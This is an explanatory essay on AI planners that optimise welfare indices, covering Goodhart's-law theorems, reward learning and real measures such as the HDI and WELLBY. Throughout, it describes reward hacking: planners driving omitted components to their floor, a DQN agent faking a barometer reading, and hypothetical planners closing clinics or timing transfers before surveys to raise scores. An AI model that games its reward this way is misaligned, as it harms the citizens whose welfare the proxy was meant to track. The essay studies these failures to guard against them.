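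In its first stage, two copies of the language model Gemini 3 hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They propose things people might care about, discard those they cannot measure with the available data, and write a short program to calculate each remaining one. They also guess the range of values each could take over a whole run.

In the second stage, the method generates hypothetical outcomes by drawing random values from those ranges, and presents them in pairs. One choice might be between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two components, which makes the choice easier. The method selects the pairs for which the weightings that still seem plausible give the most conflicting preferences, because those choices are the most informative. It then fits weights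 that make the preferred outcomes score higher.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They rank 500 simulated runs twice, once by the learned reward and once by the true one. The coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

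With 2,000 noisy preferences, EARS scored 0.94 on the pandemic reward without political cost and 0.73 on the one with it. If there are no ties, these scores mean the learned reward ordered about 97% and 87% of pairs correctly. Political cost may be harder to learn because it depends on whether the government tightens rules while infections are low, a combination that simple totals for restrictions and illness do not capture.

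A program, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward. The researchers had fitted this program to the ranking of the same 500 runs they used for the evaluation, which makes the test easier than it should be. In another test, Gemini 3 supplied the preferences after reading a detailed description of the true reward, including the exact trade-offs between its parts. The score was 0.71 without political cost and only 0.32 with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether human stakeholders could judge imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

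EARS, like trying many weights, cannot make up for a component that is missing from the index, in this case because the two language models did not propose it. The coefficient is also limited as a safety test, because the 500 runs come from planners at various points in their training on the true reward and so contain little of what a planner might do to exploit errors in the learned one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train planners on their learned rewards, partly because training is expensive. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the faulty pandemic reward also agreed fairly well with the true one until a planner began to maximise it.

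## What theory predicts when the index leaves something out

Pan and colleagues showed experimentally that a more capable planner can do more damage when its reward omits political cost. Theorists have looked for the conditions under which this must happen, regardless of the simulation or learning method. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the most pessimistic answer in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

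### Scarce resources and the missing component

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about several components of welfare and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one component means less of another. Each component has a minimum level. The planner's proxy omits at least one component and rises with each of the others.

They prove that if the planner keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the best possible score, every omitted component ends at its floor. If an omitted component were still above its floor, the planner could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher, so the score would not yet be the best possible.

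In an invented example, a government divides 12 units of resources among food, health and free time. True welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of anything adds less than the one before. The index includes only the square roots of food and health.

| Food, health, free time | Index | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
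| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The first move helps because people have plenty of free time and little food. Welfare peaks at (4, 4, 4), where an extra unit adds the same amount wherever it goes. After that, each unit moved out of free time lowers welfare. The index rises throughout, so the planner's reward keeps increasing even as welfare falls. Once free time drops below about 0.9 units, citizens are worse off than before the planner started.

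The final loss in this example is modest because the square root of zero is zero. If true welfare were a sum of logarithms, it would fall without limit as free time approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy can push welfare below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when components contribute separately to welfare and each extra unit adds less welfare relative to the resources it requires. Second, the lowest possible value of an omitted component must be low enough.

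The second condition suggests that legal minimums can protect something the index ignores, provided the planner cannot change them. For example, if a law guaranteed everyone at least 2 units of free time, the planner would stop at (5, 5, 2), and citizens would still be better off than at the start.

The theorem also assumes that the planner can eventually reach the highest possible proxy score. The planners in the simulated New York and the AI Economist cannot directly take away people's free time, so the theorem is a better guide to what happens as governments give a planner more powers than to these two cases.

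One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the planner leave the omitted components exactly as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, that would freeze free time at 8 and leave nothing to improve, because food and health already share the rest equally. The remedy is also hard to apply to components that nobody has thought to list.

The other remedy is to update the proxy often. Small steps are safe if the proxy contains the components that people currently value most at the margin and the planner wastes nothing. At (2, 2, 8), an extra unit of food is worth twice as much as an extra unit of free time, so rewarding food and health is guaranteed to be safe until (4, 4, 4), where an extra unit of each is worth the same. But to recognise that point, the designers must know how much people value free time, which they may not have been able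 to measure.

### Why welfare rises before it falls

Diminishing returns caused the fall in the last example, but a fall can happen without them. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain why in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later periods counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state, then adding the results, gives the policy's expected reward. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and each reward function is a direction in that space. The further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its expected reward. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces.

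If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, a planner that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards. When it reaches a face and can go no further that way, it moves along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues. This risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is small.

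A health service with a budget of 6 is a two-dimensional example. A check-up costs 1 and an operation costs 2. Patients value an operation as much as three check-ups, but the index gives them equal weight, so the angle between the two rewards is about 27°. The planner starts with neither and adds both at the same rate until the money runs out.

| Check-ups | Operations | Index | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
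| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Once the budget is spent, the planner can raise the index only by replacing each operation with two check-ups. Welfare falls from then on, even though there are no diminishing returns and the index counts both services.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is by generating many small artificial environments, including grids to cross, branching trees and worlds with random rules. In each, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies at different distances from it by blending in another random reward in varying proportions. Optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments. We can infer little about governments from this percentage, because officials do not create their indices by mixing random numbers into a true measure of welfare.

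### Stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designers choose an angle θ that they believe is at least as large as the true angle between the proxy and true welfare. At each step they divide the planner's gain in the proxy, per unit of distance moved, by the gain it would make if it could still move straight in the proxy's direction, and they stop when this ratio falls below sin θ. If θ is in fact large enough, true welfare cannot have started to fall by then.

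In the health service, replacing operations with check-ups raises the index at 32% of the original rate. Designers who allow for an angle of 27° between the index and true welfare set their threshold at 45%, the sine of that angle. Because 32% is below this threshold, they stop the planner at two operations and two check-ups, where true welfare reaches its peak of 8 along this path. Designers who wrongly believe that the angle is at most 10° set the threshold at 17%, so they let the planner continue, and true welfare falls to 6.

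Caution can also mean missing gains in welfare. If patients valued an operation at only 1.5 check-ups, the true angle would be about 11°, and the replacement would raise welfare from 5 to 6. Designers who allowed for 27° would stop too soon and miss that gain. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall matters more than performing well.

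A government might be able to estimate the angle if the index had the right components and only their weights were in doubt. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on expert judgement or, when the proxy comes from data, on the amount of data behind it. The angle is harder to estimate when a component is missing. If the missing component is unrelated to the index and matters as much as everything in the index combined, the angle is 45°. If it matters a quarter as much, the angle is about 14°. To choose between these figures, officials would have to judge the importance of something they have not thought of. Even for known components, *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that social welfare is difficult to estimate, and that evaluating a policy requires either control over it or an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

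As with the pandemic planner's proxy, a metric that closely tracks welfare under past policies can still mislead a government. In the discussion of the team's blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a commenter argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is never wrong by more than some small amount, maximising it loses at most twice that amount. Problems arise when a proxy stops being even roughly right, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors agreed that two rewards can seem close under current behaviour and still be far apart by the paper's measure, which gives equal weight to situations that rarely occur. A government that estimated the angle from its existing policies could therefore choose too small a θ and lose the guarantee.

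Designers who learn a reward from people's choices face a related limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the true gain over a starting policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons people made between pairs of options, K measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, σ is the spread in the options' true value, and p is the share of options relevant to a given decision. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger departure cannot raise the ceiling on the gain and risks over-optimising the proxy. More comparisons raise the ceiling only slowly. If every option is relevant, going from 1,000 to a million raises it by about 40%. Experiments with language models closely fitted the predicted pattern, but nobody has tested it on a tax planner.

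### Mistaking an indicator for a cause

A planner can also fail when its reward is perfect but it cannot see something that matters. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates this with a dog that wants to go for a walk in Scotland. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, determines whether sun or rain is likely. The dog can see a barometer, which is right 90% of the time. The dog can wait, leave with a coat, leave without one, or press a button that makes the barometer read "high" whatever the pressure.

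The dog earns 8 for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for wearing one in the rain. It loses 8 for choosing wrongly and 1 for waiting or pressing the button. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After the dog has pressed the button, the chance of sun is only 50%, so leaving without a coat earns zero on average.

Ashton trained two kinds of learner. An *off-policy* learner estimates the value of the best policy from experience it may have gathered while following other policies. An *on-policy* learner evaluates and improves the policy it is currently following. The off-policy learner was DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. In all ten training runs, it learned to press the button when the reading was low, and it earned 2.05 on average. The on-policy learner, A2C, learned in all ten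 runs to wait for a genuine high reading and earned 4.15. When Ashton let the learners see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time.

Ashton suspects that DQN failed because it learned from a store of past experiences that did not record whether the dog had just pressed the button. The store mixed good walks after genuine high readings with disappointing walks after false ones. Off-policy updating may have made this worse by crediting the button with rewards that came from other policies.

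Tabular Q-learning is off-policy too, because its update uses the highest entry for the next state even if the planner then takes a different action. Consider a government that sees only how many people claim unemployment benefit. Few claims usually mean that jobs are plentiful, but the government can also reduce claims by tightening the eligibility rules, which creates no jobs. Suppose the future is worth 10 when claims are low because of a boom, and 2 when they are low because of a tightening. If the planner meets both cases equally often, its highest entry for "low claims" settles near 6. The update then treats each tightening as leading to a state worth 6, when the real value is 2. A more accurate welfare index would not fix this, because the planner still could not tell the two cases apart.

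One toy problem cannot show that on-policy learning is safe. Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded and leaves open whether its success was a quirk of the example. Giving the learner a record of its own recent actions might also solve the problem, although a real policy's effects can last much longer than a short record covers. The experiment is still a good reason to give a Q-learning government a record of what it has recently done to each indicator it observes.

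Something that causes welfare can also mislead a planner if the index counts a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a simple case that fits public works. Suppose that each month of building a bridge lowers citizens' welfare by 1 point, opening it raises welfare by 20, and another 100 months pass on average before a new bridge is worth starting. Finishing each bridge in a month yields 19 points every 102 months, or 0.19 a month. If the index adds 1 point for each month of construction instead of subtracting 1, because construction usually leads to bridges, finishing bridges scores 0.21 a month and building forever scores 1. The planner therefore chooses endless construction, which lowers welfare by 1 point a month and is the worst possible policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and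 ends can have this result when the end is valuable but rarely available and the means can go on indefinitely.

### When an incomplete index is good enough

An omitted component is safe if harming it lowers the index enough. For instance, rested people tend to be healthier, so a health measure captures some of the value of free time. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an agent with limited resources puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation misses. They accept that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on measured ones, which reduces this distortion but does not remove it unless the link is perfect.

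In the 12-unit example, suppose the health measure captures half the value of free time, so the index becomes √food + √health + ½√(free time). The planner then chooses 5.33 units of food, 5.33 of health and 1.33 of free time. True welfare is 5.77, which is above the starting value of 5.66 and well above 4.90, but below the maximum of 6.00.

The form of the link matters as much as its strength. If a unit of free time improved measured health half as much as a unit of health spending, the planner would still cut free time to zero, because health spending improves it more. Data showing that free time and health rose together in the past would not show whether the link takes this form.

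Another defence is to restrict the planner's choices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Joar Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" proxies. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. If the planner can vary its policy continuously, the only useful unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. If it must choose from a finite list, an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists under mild conditions. For example, the index of food and health is safe if the list contains only (2, 2, 8) and (4, 4, 4). Designers could therefore let a planner choose among a few tax schedules that people have already examined, but they would give up the unfamiliar schedules that make a learning planner attractive.

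Strong optimisation of an incomplete index can still improve welfare. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the proxy as true welfare plus an error, and consider a planner who accepts only policies with extremely high proxy scores. If welfare and the error both follow bell curves and the error varies less, true welfare keeps rising with the proxy score. When the two are independent and welfare has twice the variance of the error, each extra point on the proxy adds about two thirds of a point of welfare, even though the correlation between proxy and welfare among the accepted policies shrinks towards zero.

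The outcome changes if huge errors are rare but not negligible, because an extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors also tend to accompany low welfare, and optimisation drives welfare to its minimum. A mean quality of life that rises when the poorest citizens die has this kind of error.

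Other recent work supports limiting how hard a decent proxy is optimised. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that in sufficiently complex environments a very capable agent with a fixed proxy does worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. But they also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. A planner that sets a few tax rates in a small simulation is far from the case of a very capable agent in a complex environment.

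To find the right amount of optimisation, a government needs some information about true welfare. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for one family of methods for choosing a language model's output, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or reverses direction exactly once. If welfare under a planner behaved the same way, a government would not need to measure it continuously. It could increase optimisation in steps, occasionally check welfare by some means other than the index, and go back a step when welfare began to fall.

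## The quality-of-life measures that real governments use

Governments and international organisations already publish measures of how well people live, and designers could use any of them as a planner's reward. Most of these measures began as statistics for comparing countries or tracking progress. A strange trade-off between health and income can remain in such a statistic for years without doing much harm, but a planner would act on it as soon as doing so raised its reward.

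### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite index of this kind is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list its components: life expectancy at birth, national income per person, and education, which combines the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect.

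The UNDP converts each component into a score between 0 and 1. According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, the life-expectancy scale runs from 20 to 85 years and the income scale from $100 to $75,000, after adjusting for prices. Income enters as a logarithm, so each extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer. With life expectancy L and income Y, the scores are

health = (L − 20) / 65

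income = ln(Y / 100) / ln(750)

and the index is the geometric mean, the cube root of health × education × income.

Until 2010, the UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as the arithmetic mean of its health, education and income scores, so a gain of 0.1 on income made up for a loss of 0.1 on health, even in a country where health was already poor. The geometric mean, which replaced it, makes a very low score harder to offset because it responds to percentage changes, and a loss of 0.1 is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one.

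As a side effect, the switch changed how much income a year of life expectancy is worth in the index. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. Under the formula above, this is Y × ln(Y / 100) / (L − 20) for small changes. Under an arithmetic mean with the same limits, it would be about 10% of income in every country. The table applies both calculations to two invented countries.

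| Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | $102 | $58 |
| $40,000 | 80 | $4,070 | $3,990 |

The rich country's figure hardly changes, but the poor country's falls by more than 40%. A poor country has a low income score, so a few extra dollars raise it by a large percentage. Using 2008 data, Ravallion found that the new formula lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. A year was valued at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country, which was less than 0.3% of average income there, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times Zimbabwe's.

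In the poorer country of the table, a hypothetical planner can close rural clinics and spend the money on roads. This would lower life expectancy from 60 to 59 and raise income by $70 per person. Because the HDI would rise, the planner closes the clinics. Under the old arithmetic mean, the index would have fallen and the planner would have kept them open. The UNDP changed the formula to discourage lopsided development, and does not seem to have intended to lower the value the index places on lives in poor countries.

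Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the revised index values an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return. Expected schooling depends on enrolment, so a planner could collect much of this reward by keeping teenagers enrolled, even if they learned nothing.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index for the UNDP, replied that these trade-offs were not relevant to it and that calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion pointed out in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs. Rodríguez's position is tenable, if awkward, for a statistic that only describes countries, but not for a reward, because a planner that must choose between clinics and roads has only these trade-offs to guide it.

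Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI with better trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the trade-offs are more sensible but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly, and shows how to build an index that does both well. A planner making modest changes within one country would mostly need sensible trade-offs, so an index that people trust for its plausible country rankings may still be a bad reward.

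Some governments already use the Human Development Index (HDI) to set goals and guide policy. Zakaria Zoundi, of the UNDP's Human Development Report Office, writes that Brunei aims to rank among the world's top ten by 2035, and that Brazil adapted the index to help local governments target social policies. The standard index uses average income, so moving money from the poor to the rich leaves its income score unchanged. The UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which would be a safer target because its score falls when income becomes more unequal.

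### Weights chosen by users, and people counted above a line

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, leaves the choice of weights in its Better Life Index to users. The index covers 11 topics, including housing, jobs, safety and work-life balance. On its website, users rate how much each topic matters to them and see how countries compare under those weights.

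This works well for a website, where everyone can have a different ranking, but a planner has to choose one policy for everyone. Suppose it has three options, with these scores:

| Policy | Health | Income | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One citizen cares only about health, another only about income, and a third only about free time. If they vote on each pair of policies, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two votes to one. Whichever policy the planner picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

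*Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes the general result behind such examples. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a number of reasonable-looking conditions, only a dictatorship always combines individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society. Averaging the citizens' weights avoids the circle because it uses the scores as well as the rankings. In this example, though, the average weights give all three policies the same total, so a slightly different mix of citizens would break the tie. Visitors to an OECD website are also unlikely to be representative of any population.

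Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index has 33 weighted indicators in nine domains, including health, living standards, culture and use of time. Each indicator has a threshold for sufficiency. Anyone who meets thresholds carrying at least 66% of the total weight counts as happy and scores 1. Everyone else scores the weighted share of thresholds they meet. The index is the average score of the people surveyed.

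The threshold directs attention to people who lack several things at once, which is a sensible aim for a report. Used as a reward, it would give a large bonus for small improvements near the line. Lifting someone from 60% to 66% raises their contribution from 0.60 to 1, a gain of 0.40, while lifting someone much worse off from 30% to 50% adds only 0.20. The reward also stays the same when a person falls from 95% to 66%. A planner with a limited budget would therefore help people just below the line, and it could do this by taking things from those well above it.

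### Asking people how satisfied they are

A government can ask people to judge their own lives instead of drawing up a list of what makes a life go well. The standard British question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). One point on this scale for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY.

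The UK has gone further than most countries in giving this unit an official role. In its 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, set the value of a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial shows that a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per participant per year. Officials estimate the effect statistically by comparing the life satisfaction of people who did and did not experience the programme, rather than by asking people how much it improved their lives.

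The WELLBY method can give very different values from other methods. A study for the water company Anglian Water estimated the harm to a household from sewage flooding outside the home. The WELLBY method gave £16,375, while surveys that asked customers how much they would pay to reduce the risk gave £7,200. A planner choosing between flood defences and other projects would value protection from this flooding more than twice as highly under the WELLBY.

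Frijters, Clark, Krekel and Layard (2019) argue in *A Happy Choice* that life satisfaction should be the goal of government. They say it is cheap to measure and easy to explain, and that researchers have collected a huge amount of data on what affects it. Above all, they argue, it "takes individuals seriously as political agents", because citizens judge their own lives.

This is a strong argument, because life satisfaction can reflect components that designers leave out of an index. Someone who loses a job or a friend can still report lower life satisfaction, even though the simulated New York's index counted neither. Citizens also set the weights themselves, instead of having the designers of a composite index choose for them.

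Frijters and colleagues also give evidence that the answers are informative. Friends and relatives can partly predict them. People with low job satisfaction are more likely to quit, and married people with low life satisfaction are more likely to see their marriages break up. In an experiment by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, people said which of two options, such as more income with less sleep, would make them happier and which they would choose. More than a quarter chose the option they thought would make them less happy in only one of 17 scenarios. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices. Adding 11 other aspects of life, such as control and social status, raised this to only 41%.

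A government that maximised life satisfaction would spend money differently. In the British data that Frijters and colleagues discuss, income, health, employment and a few other factors explained 19% of the variation in adults' life satisfaction. Income accounted for only about a tenth of that, while mental health and having a partner mattered much more. The Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* compares 31 policies in high-income countries. Mental health programmes saved more money than they cost, whereas Britain's Winter Fuel Allowance, a payment towards heating bills, cost over $100,000 per WELLBY.

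A reward based on total WELLBYs would also partly solve the problem of deaths, because each death removes that person's future years from the total. Frijters and Krekel (2025), in *WELLBY*, describe the WELLBY as a measure of both the quality and the length of life. However, a planner could raise the total by increasing the population, even if everyone became less satisfied. Designers who don't want this could count only the people alive at the start.

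The question still misses some things. The Treasury warns that slightly safer roads are unlikely to affect anyone's reported satisfaction, and that the method poorly captures the value people place on things they do not use, such as a forest they will never visit. Frijters and colleagues add that people can lie, that questionnaire design can change the answers, and that individual answers are so volatile that researchers need large samples. They compare the WELLBY to the QALY, which health services adopted in an imperfect form and then improved, and conclude that "measurement does not need to be perfect to be useful". That is reasonable for officials who can correct a bad result, but a planner that learns from every flaw in its reward may need a higher standard.

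### Whether a point is always the same size

The Treasury states in its guidance that wellbeing studies typically assume that moving from 3 to 4 on the scale adds as much wellbeing as moving from 7 to 8. People may not use the scale that way. Their answers show that 8 is better than 7, but not by how much.

Suppose two citizens answer on a three-step scale. Under policy A both answer 2, and under policy B one answers 1 and the other answers 3. If the steps are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, the policies tie.

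| Value of the three answers | Mean under A (2, 2) | Mean under B (1, 3) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 1, 2, 2.2 | 2 | 1.6 | A |

The order of the answers is the same in every row. B is better if the top answer stands for great joy, but A is better if it stands for barely more than the middle answer does. We cannot tell from the answers alone which row is right.

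Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that ranking two groups by average happiness without further assumptions requires conditions that are unlikely ever to hold, and that this affects almost everything researchers have concluded from happiness surveys. The usual statistical models assume a particular shape for the distribution of happiness, but even then the ranking is secure only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups. They tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for a ranking without such assumptions.

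Stretching the scale can reverse a comparison only when a change pushes people up at some points of the scale and down at others, as Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) explain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. Switching from A to B lowers the share of citizens who answer at least 2 but raises the share who answer 3, so which one scores higher depends on the size of the steps between answers. If B had produced answers of 2 and 3, it would score higher than A on any scale that keeps the answers in order.

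In a later version of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unequal the gaps between neighbouring answers on a scale must be before a result changes. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest value it could have. The result is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. A scale of 1, 2, 5 scores 0.5. Even slightly unequal gaps break an exact tie, but reversing a clear lead takes more. For example, answers of (1, 1, 3) overtake (2, 2, 2) only if the top answer is worth more than 4, which corresponds to a score above 0.33.

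Their experiments suggest that people use the scale only slightly unevenly. They recalculated over 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. About 60% of the results could change direction if any ordered scale was allowed, but only about 25% could if the scale was no more uneven than people plausibly make it. About 95% of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level on any ordered scale. Bond and Lang are therefore right about the logic, but most published findings, especially the precise ones, keep their direction despite this criticism.

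This reassures a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy, but it is less help to a planner that has to compare the harm of unemployment with that of a loss of income. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such trade-offs vary substantially even across plausible scales. Suppose a planner can fund either a programme that raises ten people from 3 to 4 or one that raises eleven people from 7 to 8. Both do good on either scale, but which does more depends on the intervals. If the intervals are even, helping the eleven is better, by 11 points to 10. If the step from 3 to 4 is really 15% larger than the step from 7 to 8, helping the ten is better, by 11.5 points to 11.

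Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem. The economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use the time people take to answer, since a quick answer suggests that the person's true state is far from the boundary between two answers. Others compare medians, because stretching a scale never changes which person is in the middle. However, the median would be a poor reward. If five citizens answer 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the planner could let the two least satisfied fall to 0 without lowering the median.

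### Adaptation to hardship

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may come to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies, because constant frustration would be unbearable. Their reported satisfaction would then understate how much they lack. Sen's alternative, the capability approach, is to judge a life by what a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. The HDI is a rough attempt to apply this approach, using health, schooling and income to represent a much longer list of capabilities.

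Frey and Stutzer review evidence that people adapt. On average, life satisfaction falls when someone acquires a moderate disability but almost fully recovers within two years. At least two thirds of the satisfaction from a rise in income wears off after about a year, as people come to want more.

A planner rewarded in WELLBYs would treat this recovery as real. If a moderate disability lowers satisfaction by 1 point and the loss shrinks steadily to nothing over two years, the total loss is 1 WELLBY, so the planner would pay at most £13,000 to prevent a disability that lasts 40 years. Without adaptation, the loss would be 40 WELLBYs, or £520,000 before discounting later years. The planner might also discover that taxing people who have learned to live with little reduces satisfaction least. Frey and Stutzer raise this possibility when they ask whether a government should exempt materialists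 from tax because losing money hurts them more.

Defenders of life satisfaction can reply that adaptation is often a real improvement. A disabled person who reports a good life may know more about it than an able-bodied official who assumes it must be miserable. People also don't adapt fully to everything. In the same research, life satisfaction recovered only partly after a severe disability. The capability approach also has the problem of weights, because someone has to decide which capabilities count and how much.

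Frey and Stutzer conclude that society has to decide how policy should treat adaptation before anyone maximises happiness, though they don't consider adaptation itself a flaw in how happiness is measured. This seems right. A government might accept that people who have adapted to a disability are genuinely satisfied, and still refuse to save money by allowing more people to become disabled. It could do both by measuring life satisfaction and guaranteeing certain capabilities by law, as a minimum that the planner cannot lower.

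### When the happiness figure becomes a target

Frey and Stutzer's main objection is that once a government's success depends on a happiness figure, officials have a political reason to improve the figure without making people happier. Governments have done this with other statistics. Some lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Countries that wanted to join Europe's monetary union had to keep their budget deficits to 3% of national income, and several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to comply. A government that could not manipulate one happiness measure could switch to another that made it look better.

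Citizens may also report a lower score than their true one if they know that low scores attract public money. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that people can no longer trust a national happiness index once it becomes a policy goal. Stutzer (2019) makes the same objection in *Happiness and Public Policy*.

Individual citizens who give false answers are probably little danger. In a survey of 100,000 people, one who answers 3 points too low changes the mean by only 0.00003, so a person acting alone has little reason to do it. An organised campaign is more dangerous, because if 5% of respondents did the same, the mean would fall by 0.15 points, close to the 0.2-point effect in the Treasury's example. A region or profession that wanted more money might manage this, especially if the government published separate figures for each group.

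An independent statistics office could run the survey with wording fixed in advance. That would stop a minister from rewriting the question, but a planner could still exploit the way people answer. According to Frey and Stutzer, answers depend partly on a person's mood at the time and on the order of the questions. A planner that controlled the timing of transfers might learn that paying them just before the survey raises the score more than spreading them over the year. Random survey dates would help against this, but designers have to think of each such trick or notice it in the results.

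Frey and Stutzer also doubt that politicians would maximise happiness even if they could measure it perfectly. In their model, politicians care about voters' happiness, private benefits and ideology, and must win enough votes to stay in office. They maximise happiness only under very restrictive conditions. A planner has no career or party, but the objection still applies to the people who choose its reward, decide whose answers count and can retrain it before an election.

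Frey and Stutzer would keep happiness statistics and publish several, including regional ones, so that voters can use them to judge politicians. They also want citizens to choose for themselves how to pursue happiness, and point out that people may care about other goals, such as loyalty or freedom. A reward-maximising planner needs a single objective, which their proposal does not provide.

### Several indicators without a total

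Bond and Lang also prefer several indicators, such as suicide, illness, length of life and environmental damage. In a Medical Xpress article (2019), Bond said that people like a single summary score because "it's a really seductive thing", but that it usually isn't the best policy. In its 2009 report, a commission on measuring social progress, led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi for the French president, argued for keeping measures of present wellbeing separate from measures of whether it can last. It compared them to a car's speed and remaining fuel. A driver needs to know both, and a number that added the two together would be no use.

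A dashboard is a set of separate indicators. The commission still allowed for summary measures. According to Frijters and colleagues, it advised people to choose the index that suited their purpose and singled out life satisfaction as the most useful summary.

A dashboard avoids arbitrary weights, but a reward-maximising learner cannot use one as it stands. If one policy scores 6 on health and 6 on income, and another scores 5 on health and 10 on income, the dashboard does not rank them because neither is better on both. Q-learning relies on finding the highest entry in its table, and there may not be one when the entries are unranked pairs of numbers.

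The designers therefore have to add a rule, and the outcome can depend on which rule they choose. Weighting the indicators equally favours the policy with more income, but it turns the dashboard back into a composite index. Putting health first, and using income only to break ties, favours the other policy. So does maximising income subject to a health score of at least 6, although lowering that minimum to 5 reverses the choice. If the planner may never make any indicator worse, it cannot move from either policy to the other, so whichever came first stays in place. The planner could also present both policies to people, as with the sets of pandemic policies described earlier, but then people make the final decision.

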